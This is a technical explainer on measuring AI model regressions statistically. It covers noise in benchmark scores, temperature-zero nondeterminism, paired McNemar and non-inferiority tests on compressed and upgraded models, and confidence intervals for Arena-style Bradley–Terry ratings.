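Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a test has very few groups, because two projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu built intervals by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's, and in the two-project case they contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results instead. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the extra error for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

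### What changes when two versions are compared

Wang concludes that extra answers are much more useful for comparing two versions on the same questions than in the cases covered so far, where most of the remaining error comes from the questions. Wang calls the variation from a model's answers "prediction noise", the variation from the choice of questions "data noise", and the two together "total noise". A tester calculates the total by adding the two variances, not the two standard errors.

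Wang measured these for pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of marked answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For MATH500, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times. Where a leaderboard had only one answer per question, as on SWE-bench Verified, Wang could estimate only the total.

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Its standard error was typically more than twice as large on MATH500, and about six times as large in an experiment on SWE-bench Verified with two models that started from the same checkpoint. Models trained on similar data tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of the questions. It doesn't remove the randomness in the models' answers, so the difference contains randomness from both.

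Suppose that both versions have the same success rate on every question of the 30-question contest, averaging 80%. If each version answers every question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √((0.08 + 0.08) / 30), or 7.3 points. If each answers every question ten times, it falls to 2.3 points. Real versions have different success rates on some questions, so the true standard error will be somewhat higher, but ten answers per question still reduce it far more than they reduce the standard error of a single score.

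Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for models scoring 50%. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also found that total noise is predictable. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is close to that of a single score, √(p × (1 − p) / n). This lets an outsider judge a published gap without seeing the individual answers. For two versions that each score about 70% on the same 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 if they answered separate sets of questions. With the individual answers, a tester can do better by counting the questions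 that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, as McNemar's test does.

There are exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reading code, data noise was larger when the models ran with little randomness. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, total noise was higher than the rule predicts. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang made no correction for grouped questions.

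Data noise also limits what reruns can achieve. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each version, and a one-point difference about 36. These figures account only for prediction noise on a fixed set of tasks. If data noise were half as large as prediction noise in a single run, it would add about 1.1 points of error regardless of the number of runs, and the tester still couldn't reliably detect a one-point decline in general ability.

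### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

A tester might try to avoid the reruns by turning off the randomness. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token at each step. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

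In practice it often doesn't, because computers round. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, so the order in which a computer adds a long list of numbers can change the total. These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one run, the most likely next word was "know", at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too.

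*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changing order to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number in the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the main cause, since the same calculation on the same chip gives identical results a thousand times in a row.

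The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. With this change, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

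Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve setups, covering every combination of two chip types, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. With numbers stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. The percentage of heads in 30 coin flips varies about as much, so setting the temperature to zero did not make the score stable. The length of the model's answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in its accuracy was only 1.04 points. Models that don't reason at length varied less on AIME, by just under 2 points, probably because short answers leave fewer chances to diverge.

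More precise arithmetic removes most of this variation. In the 32-bit format FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME didn't vary at all. On MATH500, 2.2% of its answers diverged between setups, compared with over 90% in BF16. But FP32 needs twice the memory and time, and testers who use a model through a company's servers can't choose the format. Less demanding methods exist. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that slows small batches by less than 4% but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

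Even perfect repeatability would not make the score more accurate. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gets right the questions it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong those it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance within questions falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and asking each question more times can no longer reduce it.

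Setting the temperature to zero can also change a model's score. DeepSWE-preview, one of the programming models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks in their own harness at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. The scores varied between runs about as much at zero as at the recommended temperature. Comparing an old version at the recommended temperature with a new one at zero could therefore show an 11-point decline caused only by the setting. It is safer to run both versions several times at the temperature their users will get.

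### Choosing a benchmark that can show a difference

A benchmark can have low noise and still be useless: if every model scores 50%, there is very little noise, but the scores can't show which model is better. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared 30 benchmarks using 375 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters, scores on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points. Some of this noise comes from small changes in the weights between checkpoints, so rerunning a finished model won't reveal all of it. Noise between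 checkpoints also correlated closely with the variation between training runs.

To check which benchmarks lead to good decisions, the team then trained small models on 25 datasets, ranked the datasets by the models' scores, and looked at how often larger models gave the same order. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the differences between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well.

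More questions did not always help. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, using only the 16 subjects with the best ratios gave a higher ratio than the full test, and decisions based on them were right 2.6 percentage points more often. Bad questions are part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the worst ratios. Adding questions reduces the standard error, as the formula shows, but it also shrinks the gap between models if the new questions don't separate good models from bad ones.

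Changing how a test is scored often had a larger effect. The team measured how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. This raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also suits small models that rarely get a full answer right, and may be less informative about a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering.

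Someone checking for a regression can calculate the study's ratio from earlier versions of the model that are known to differ in ability. If those versions are 8 points apart on a benchmark and reruns of one version vary by 1 point, that benchmark is more likely to reveal a decline than one where the gap is 3 points and reruns vary by 2. The tester should choose the benchmark before seeing the new version's scores. The study's own ratios are a weaker guide because they come from models trained on different data and may not apply to versions that differ only in their later training.

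## Testing two versions on the same questions

When both versions have answered the same questions under the same conditions, a tester who has the individual answers can compare the versions question by question as well as by overall score. Suppose the old version gets 850 of 1,000 benchmark questions right (85.0%) and the new one gets 832 (83.2%). If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.832 × 0.168 / 1,000), or 1.63 points. The 1.8-point drop is only 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

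The individual answers give a clearer picture:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 790 | 60 (b) | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 42 (c) | 108 | 150 |
| Total | 832 | 168 | 1,000 |

The two versions had the same result on 898 questions, so these don't affect the difference in their scores. The other 102 are flips, which one version got right and the other got wrong. Only the old version was right on 60 of them (b in the table), and only the new version was right on 42 (c), so the drop is (b − c) / n, or 18 / 1,000.

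If the two versions are equally able, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The tester therefore needs the probability of at least 60 heads in 102 tosses:

p = [C(102, 60) + C(102, 61) + … + C(102, 102)] / 2¹⁰²

where C(102, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. The answer is 0.0459. In a spreadsheet, the formula is =1-BINOM.DIST(59,102,0.5,TRUE). This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted from a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

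The standard error comes from the same two counts. Give each question a 1 for a loss, a −1 for a gain and a 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the drop, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In this example, the standard error is √(102 − 0.3) / 1,000, or 1.01 points, so the drop is about 1.8 standard errors. Pairing reduced the standard error by more than a third.

### Choosing the test before seeing the scores

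The decline is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold under a one-sided test (p = 0.046) but not under a two-sided test (p = 0.092). The 95% confidence interval, which matches the two-sided test, runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.8.

Either test is legitimate if the tester chose it in advance. A tester who looks at the scores first, then tests for a decline if they fell or an improvement if they rose, will report a change in up to 10% of comparisons between equally able versions instead of 5%. The result in the example is also fragile, because with one more gain and one fewer loss (59 losses and 43 gains), the one-sided p-value would be 0.07. The two-sided test would have required at least 62 losses out of 102 to find a significant decline.

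Even the choice between an exact test and an approximation can change whether a result is statistically significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Only one model was right on 295 questions, and only the other was right on 249. McNemar's original approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. Someone who runs both and reports the smaller p-value gets a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold, while someone who planned to use the exact test does not.

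Testers also need to set the number of questions in advance. A tester who keeps adding questions and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will eventually find a decline even if the two versions are identical. Some methods account for repeated checking, but Kotawala calculates that they need roughly twice as many questions.

### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues wanted to know whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it worse. One way to do this is to compress it, storing its weights or intermediate results with fewer bits. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and its variants on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, and several variants of larger models as well. These are five of their comparisons, each against the unmodified model:

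| Change | Lost | Gained | Answers flipped | Drop (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B model, older chips | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B model, 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B model, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 70B model, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

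The first two changes should make no difference in theory. The team tried two more such changes, one using different serving software and the other using one chip instead of eight. Each of the four changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers because of the rounding errors described earlier, but the losses and gains nearly cancelled and none of the declines was significant. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on a mathematics benchmark.

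The third and fourth rows show why the number of flips is a poor measure of decline. Both variants changed about 9% of the answers, but one had almost equal losses and gains, while the other had 199 more losses than gains. That drop of 0.79 points is 4.2 standard errors with pairing, compared with about 1.8 without it.

The evidence for the 0.29-point drop is much weaker. It comes from 20,282 questions, since the team left out the mathematics benchmark for the 70B model after a parsing problem brought even the unmodified model's score close to zero. More importantly, the team tested 17 variants and calculated three p-values for each. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for multiple tests, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 17 tests, the threshold becomes 0.003, far below the p-value of 0.025. The 0.79-point drop remains significant even when the threshold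 is divided by 51, the total number of p-values. Kübler and colleagues conclude that they can use their method to confidently attribute drops of 0.3 points to real degradation, but this result alone doesn't support that.

A 4-bit variant of the 70B model scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%, with an extremely small p-value, but compression may not be the main cause. The team suspects a bug in the serving software, because the same weights did much better in another program.

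### Combining several benchmarks

A tester with six benchmarks could run a separate test on each, but would then have to correct for running six tests. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to get a single p-value for all the benchmarks together.

- The pooled test adds up the losses and the gains across all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals. Every question has the same weight, so large benchmarks dominate.
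- The max-drop test calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. The tester then simulates coin tosses for every benchmark many times and counts how often the largest value is at least as big.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding up their logarithms. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.08, neither significant alone, give a combined p-value of 0.039.

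The team simulated up to 20 benchmarks to see when each test works best. When all the benchmarks declined slightly, with 52% of flips being losses, the pooled test detected the decline most often. When only one declined, with 58% of its flips being losses, the max-drop test did best, because pooling diluted the decline with flips from the other benchmarks. Fisher's method came between the two in both cases. A tester who expects a general decline should therefore plan to use the pooled test, and one who is worried about damage to a particular skill should plan to use the max-drop test.

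The choice of test can change the conclusion. A variant of the 8B model with 8-bit weights lost 577 correct answers and gained 549. The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.21, but the max-drop test gives 0.014, because the variant lost 17 answers and gained only 4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA result looks like damage to one skill, but it could also be chance. The study contains 98 pairings of a variant with a benchmark, and each has a 0.0036 probability of a result this lopsided by chance, so finding one somewhere would not be surprising. Testing on new science questions would settle this better than reanalysing the same 21 changed answers.

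The team flags a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In the worst case, this raises the false alarm rate to 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. Choosing one test in advance avoids this increase.

### Repeated answers and related questions

McNemar's test needs one result per question from each version. If each version answers every question several times, the tester can't add up all the losses and gains. Suppose each version in the example repeated its own answers exactly in all five runs. The totals would be 300 losses and 210 gains, and p would fall from 0.046 to about 0.00004, although the reruns added no information.

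Instead, the tester averages each version's answers to a question first and takes the difference between the averages. A permutation test then replaces the coin tosses. A computer randomly reverses the sign of each question's difference, calculates the average drop and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these random drops that are at least as large as the real one. (In practice the tester adds one to both counts, so that p is never zero.)

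Kübler and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which answered each question 24 times. Storing its working memory in 8 bits lowered the score by 0.16 points, with a p-value of 0.39. Cutting the text it could handle at once from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score by 7 points, and none of 100,000 random reversals produced a drop that large.

In Wang's SWE-bench Verified experiment, the paired difference between the two models was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

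The test also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups, the tester can apply Miller's clustered standard error to the differences between the versions' scores instead of to the scores themselves. Kotawala shows how much grouping can matter on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth on one leaderboard were 6.6 points apart, and about 430 unrelated questions would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for that raises the requirement to about 13,600 questions, more than the benchmark has. That figure is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, and plausible values run from about 7,500 to 17,700.

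### The smallest decline a test can detect

Before running a comparison, a tester can calculate how small a decline it would reliably reveal. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend publishing this number in advance. It needs only the number of questions and a guess at the share of answers that will flip:

smallest detectable decline ≈ 2.49 × √(flip rate / n)

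The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. For a two-sided test it is 2.80. The formula gives these values in points for a one-sided test:

| Questions | 5% of answers flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

In the example, 10.2% of the answers flipped, so the test could reliably detect a decline of about 2.5 points. A true decline of 1.8 points would reach significance only 56% of the time.

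When more answers flip between right and wrong from one version to the other, a decline of a given size is harder to detect, because the excess of losses over gains has to stand out from more random variation. The flip rate is unknown before the test, but earlier upgrades of the same model give a rough estimate. Running the old version twice gives a lower figure, because it captures only the flips that come from noise.

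The formula is too optimistic for very small tests. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents with 60 tasks per benchmark, points out that a two-sided exact test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach significance, since five give a p-value of 0.0625. Six out of 60 is 10 percentage points, so no smaller change can be significant. If a method truly improved 5% of the tasks, the test would have a 7.9% chance of detecting it with 60 tasks and would need 157 tasks for an 80% chance.

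Kotawala applied the two-sided version of the calculation to published leaderboards, to check whether each benchmark had enough questions to detect the observed gap between two models with 80% power. The benchmark was too small in 11 of 40 comparisons between small models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. It was also too small for four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other in the MMLU-Pro top ten.

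For the example with 1,000 questions, the ratio is 0.41, because detecting a 1.8-point difference with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 2,460 questions. A low ratio doesn't invalidate a significant result. Kotawala notes that for a single pair the ratio only restates the p-value, and that a ratio of 1 requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than the threshold for significance. The calculation is more useful for planning a test, when the tester enters the smallest decline that would matter instead of the observed one.

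G*Power and R's pwr package, two common tools for planning tests, calculate the number of questions needed for unpaired scores. Users may try to correct for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the versions, but Kotawala shows that this gives only half the number needed. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, it gives 515 questions for telling 65% from 60%, instead of 1,028.

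Questions on which the versions agree don't affect the test, so a tester can save money by leaving out those that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Leaving these out removed nearly half the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips for one compressed variant and 89% for another. Leaving out such questions is riskier when the new version has had different training. A question that the old version always got right can only flip as a loss, so removing it may remove evidence that the new version is worse.

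### Showing that any decline is small

A tester can exclude any decline above a limit set in advance, as in the first section. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test and the limit its margin. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out, the null hypothesis is then that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and rejecting it means that any decline is smaller. At the 5% level, this requires

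observed drop + 1.645 × standard error < margin

In the example, the upper limit on the decline is 1.8 + 1.645 × 1.01, or about 3.5 points. The tester can therefore conclude that any decline is smaller than 4 points, but not that it is smaller than 3.

The new version is therefore significantly worse by the one-sided McNemar test and also non-inferior with a margin of 4 points. These results are compatible, and together they indicate a decline of between zero and 3.5 points. *NOLLI* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing models on English and Korean puzzles. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four of the twelve models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10. For a new version of a model, a margin of 10 points would allow losses that most users would notice.

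The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen an upper limit of 3.5 points can choose a margin of 4 to fit it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on something outside the test, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make automated decisions, set a margin of 2 points in advance because its paired comparisons could not detect a smaller difference. It recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences.

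A model can fail the test without having got worse. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed programming models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points, or about 16 tasks. After correction for several tests, the p-value was below 0.001 for the model with 3 billion weights, but 0.051 for those with 1.5 and 7 billion. The study narrowly failed to rule out a 3-point decline for these two, but their true decline may be zero.

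Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. In the first section's example, two versions that tied at 70% would each have had to answer about 1,260 questions to exclude a decline of three points. If they answer the same questions, and one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, about 300 are enough.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses published results to estimate how many questions a tester should plan for. Compressed models typically flip 14% of the answers on MMLU, so showing that a compressed model is less than 2 points worse than the original takes 2,164 questions, and showing that it is less than 1 point worse takes 8,656. GPQA is harder, but only 4.8% of its answers typically flip, so 749 questions are enough for a 2-point margin. These estimates are for two models that are equally good. If the compressed model is actually 1 point worse,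 showing that the decline is below 2 points takes four times as many questions.

Singh says the figures give 80% power to show equivalence, which means ruling out both a decline and an improvement as large as the margin. The formula gives 80% power only for ruling out a decline. The power to rule out both is about 60%, and raising it to 80% would take about 38% more questions. Upgrades tend to flip more answers than compression does, so a tester comparing versions should measure the flip rate instead of relying on these figures.

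Few published comparisons come close to this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from papers, model descriptions and software vendors. None came with a margin set in advance. In 1,398 comparisons of models compressed by volunteers, 4.9% were precise enough to rule out a difference of 2 points, and 26.5% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest were too small to support either conclusion.

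### Losses behind a small average change

A non-inferior version can still fail many questions that its predecessor got right, if it gains about as many elsewhere. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar case for a reward model, which judges other models' answers. Compression made 60 of its 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better (p = 1.00).

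Some of these flips are noise, and one answer per question isn't enough to tell them from real changes. This is why Cacioli collected ten answers to each question, at a temperature of 0.7, in the comparison of Llama and Qwen versions described in the first section. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics.

Cacioli decided which changes were real by using the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The index is the change in a question's success rate divided by the standard error of that change, and a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama 3 and 3.1, the threshold was a change of 0.167, so a question that went from seven right answers out of ten to five counted as reliably worse.

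By this measure, Llama 3.1 got better on 11.0% of questions and worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 got better on 15.3% and worse on 12.7%. Among the questions that changed reliably, the median change was 5 answers out of 10 for Llama and 9 out of 10 for Qwen. More than half the questions could show little, because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong.

The index uses the same threshold for every question, although answers vary most on questions with a success rate near 50%. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten tries will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would count all of these differences as reliable.

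Cacioli checked for this by shuffling the version labels and counting again. For Llama, 95% of the shuffles produced at most 229 changes in each direction, compared with 321 improvements and 270 losses in the real data. For Qwen, the limit was 299. The 306 improvements barely exceeded it, and the 254 losses were below it. The Llama result is also less secure than it seems, because the paper's percentages for the full benchmark correspond to about 206 losses instead of 270, and 206 would be below the limit. The study is good evidence that improvements and losses coexist, but its percentages probably include many changes that are only noise.

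Cacioli also tested a single run at temperature zero on the Llama pair. It missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged had not reliably changed. The models in the study were small and compressed, and Cacioli used only one benchmark.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran a stricter version of the experiment on three of OpenAI's commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, at medium reasoning effort. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. When they shuffled the version labels, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed questions.

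| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
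| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved results on some questions and worsened them on others, regardless of how the average changed. The upgrade to GPT-5.5 raised the IFBench score but worsened results on 8.3% of the questions, so a company whose work resembles those questions would have had reason to complain.

The percentages would be lower on most popular benchmarks, since Xu and Wu chose tests because they have many questions that the models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. They also tested the three models one after another over two weeks, so any change in how OpenAI served them during that time would count as a difference between versions.

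Reliable losses on particular questions don't prove that a version is worse at the subject as a whole. On Omni-MATH, Sol got worse on 15 of the 100 problems and better on 9. Treating these 24 problems as coin tosses gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15, so a different set of 100 problems might show no decline. On IFBench, Sol got worse on about 40 of the 300 questions and better on 20, which gives a p-value of 0.007. That decline would probably appear on new questions of the same kind, although it almost disappears when the scoring program ignores small differences in format.

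## Reading Elo-style rankings and their confidence intervals

The tests described so far use questions with right answers. Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, instead shows users two unnamed models' answers to their request and asks them to pick the better one or declare a tie. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models. It scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1504 and both of its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, at 1502. To judge whether a two-point drop means anything, a reader needs to know how Arena turns votes into scores.

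### From votes to scores

People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that updates a player's rating after each game. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. The method gives each language model a single score and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

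where the gap is A's score minus B's. For any set of scores, this formula gives the probability of each vote. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the software searches for the scores that make it as large as possible. With only two models the answer is simple. If A wins 529 votes out of 1,000, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(529 / 471), or 20 points.

With more models, the scores can also rank two that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each gap is 70 points, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, and the fitted scores depend on which pairs were compared most often.

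The number 400 only sets the scale, and Arena calls it cosmetic. But most statistical software uses natural logarithms, so anyone recalculating the scores has to multiply its results by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. Multiplying by 400 instead would make every gap 2.3 times too large.

The basic rating model does not account for ties, a weakness that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which brings their scores closer together. Suppose A wins 40 votes, B wins 30, and 30 are ties. A scores 55% and leads by 35 points if the ties are counted this way, or 57% and 50 points if they are left out.

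Arena also publishes a version of its text ranking that excludes ties. In November 2026 that version used about 24% fewer votes, and the gap between first and sixth place was 28 points instead of 23. One Anthropic model was 11th with ties and 9th without. If a reader takes the older model's score from one table and the newer model's from the other, the scores could differ only because of how ties are treated.

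### How wide the intervals are

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew random samples from its votes, refitted the scores to each sample and looked at how much they varied. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. The formula is based on how quickly the likelihood falls as a score moves away from its best-fitting value. If the likelihood falls quickly, the votes determine the score precisely and the interval is narrow.

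At the same time, Arena began giving less weight to battles between pairs of models that are often matched, so that heavily tested models don't dominate the fit. This widened the intervals. It has published the code for both steps, so outsiders can check the calculation on the votes it releases.

For a model that meets well-measured opponents of about its own strength, a simple rule comes close to the full calculation:

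95% margin ≈ 681 / √votes

The rule gives ±10.4 points for 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for 20,779. Arena reported ±10 and ±5 for the two models with those vote counts in November 2026. For a model with 84,375 votes, the rule gives ±2.3 and Arena reported ±3. The rule treats votes as independent, so if a few people cast many of them, the true error is larger than the rule gives, just as it is when several questions share a passage.

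A head-to-head comparison of two versions needs about (1.4 / (win rate − 0.5))² votes to detect a gap of a given size with 80% power in a two-sided test.

| Gap (points) | Win rate of the better version | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 240,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 45 | 56.4% | 470 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

A 20-point gap is smaller than it looks on a ranking, because the better version wins only 53 votes out of 100 instead of 50. At 45 points, the size of Astra's drop on GDPval-AA, the weaker version still wins almost 44 out of 100. The table counts only decisive votes. If 24% of votes are ties, collecting 2,400 decisive votes takes about 3,100 votes.

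Two versions of a model rarely face each other on Arena, because most of their battles are against other companies' models. The gap between them therefore has to be estimated from two separate ratings, and the errors in both add up. Detecting a 20-point gap this way takes about 4,700 decisive votes for each version, and the total is four times what a direct contest would need. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer the old version will learn more from a few thousand direct comparisons than from a public ranking.

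### Rank spread and overlapping intervals

In November 2025 Arena began to show two kinds of rank beside each score. The raw rank is the model's position when all the models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

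Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. That label is reasonable for a table, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) fitted scores to votes that Arena had released on 45 models. OpenAI's o3 came second with 1082.7 points (interval 1076.2 to 1089.2), and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came seventh with 1069.6 (interval 1061.8 to 1077.3). The intervals overlap by about a point, and the rank spreads, 2 to 7 and 2 to 8, also overlap.

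The two ratings should be compared using the confidence interval of their difference. Their margins are 6.5 and 7.8 points. Large errors in opposite directions are unlikely to occur together, so the margin of the difference is √(6.5² + 7.8²), or 10.2, rather than their sum. The gap of 13.1 points therefore has an interval from 3 to 23 points, which excludes zero. When two intervals have equal width, the difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.41 times the margin of each, even though the intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice that margin.

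This calculation treats the two errors as independent, but scores fitted together share opponents, so their errors are usually related. The full calculation subtracts twice the covariance, a measure of how the errors vary together, which the fitting software can supply.

The Fable scores don't establish whether Fable 5.1 is worse than Fable 5. Earlier in November, Arena gave margins of ±4 for Fable 5 and ±5 for Fable 5.1. The same method gives the two-point drop a margin of ±6.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 4.

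This works for a pair chosen in advance. But 45 models form 990 pairs, enough for dozens of false alarms. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore compared each model with the 44 others and corrected for the number of tests. Their rank intervals matched Arena's for about half the models and were wider for most of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4's interval, for example, widened from 27–32 to 25–35. After the correction, o3 and the experimental Llama are no longer distinguishable.

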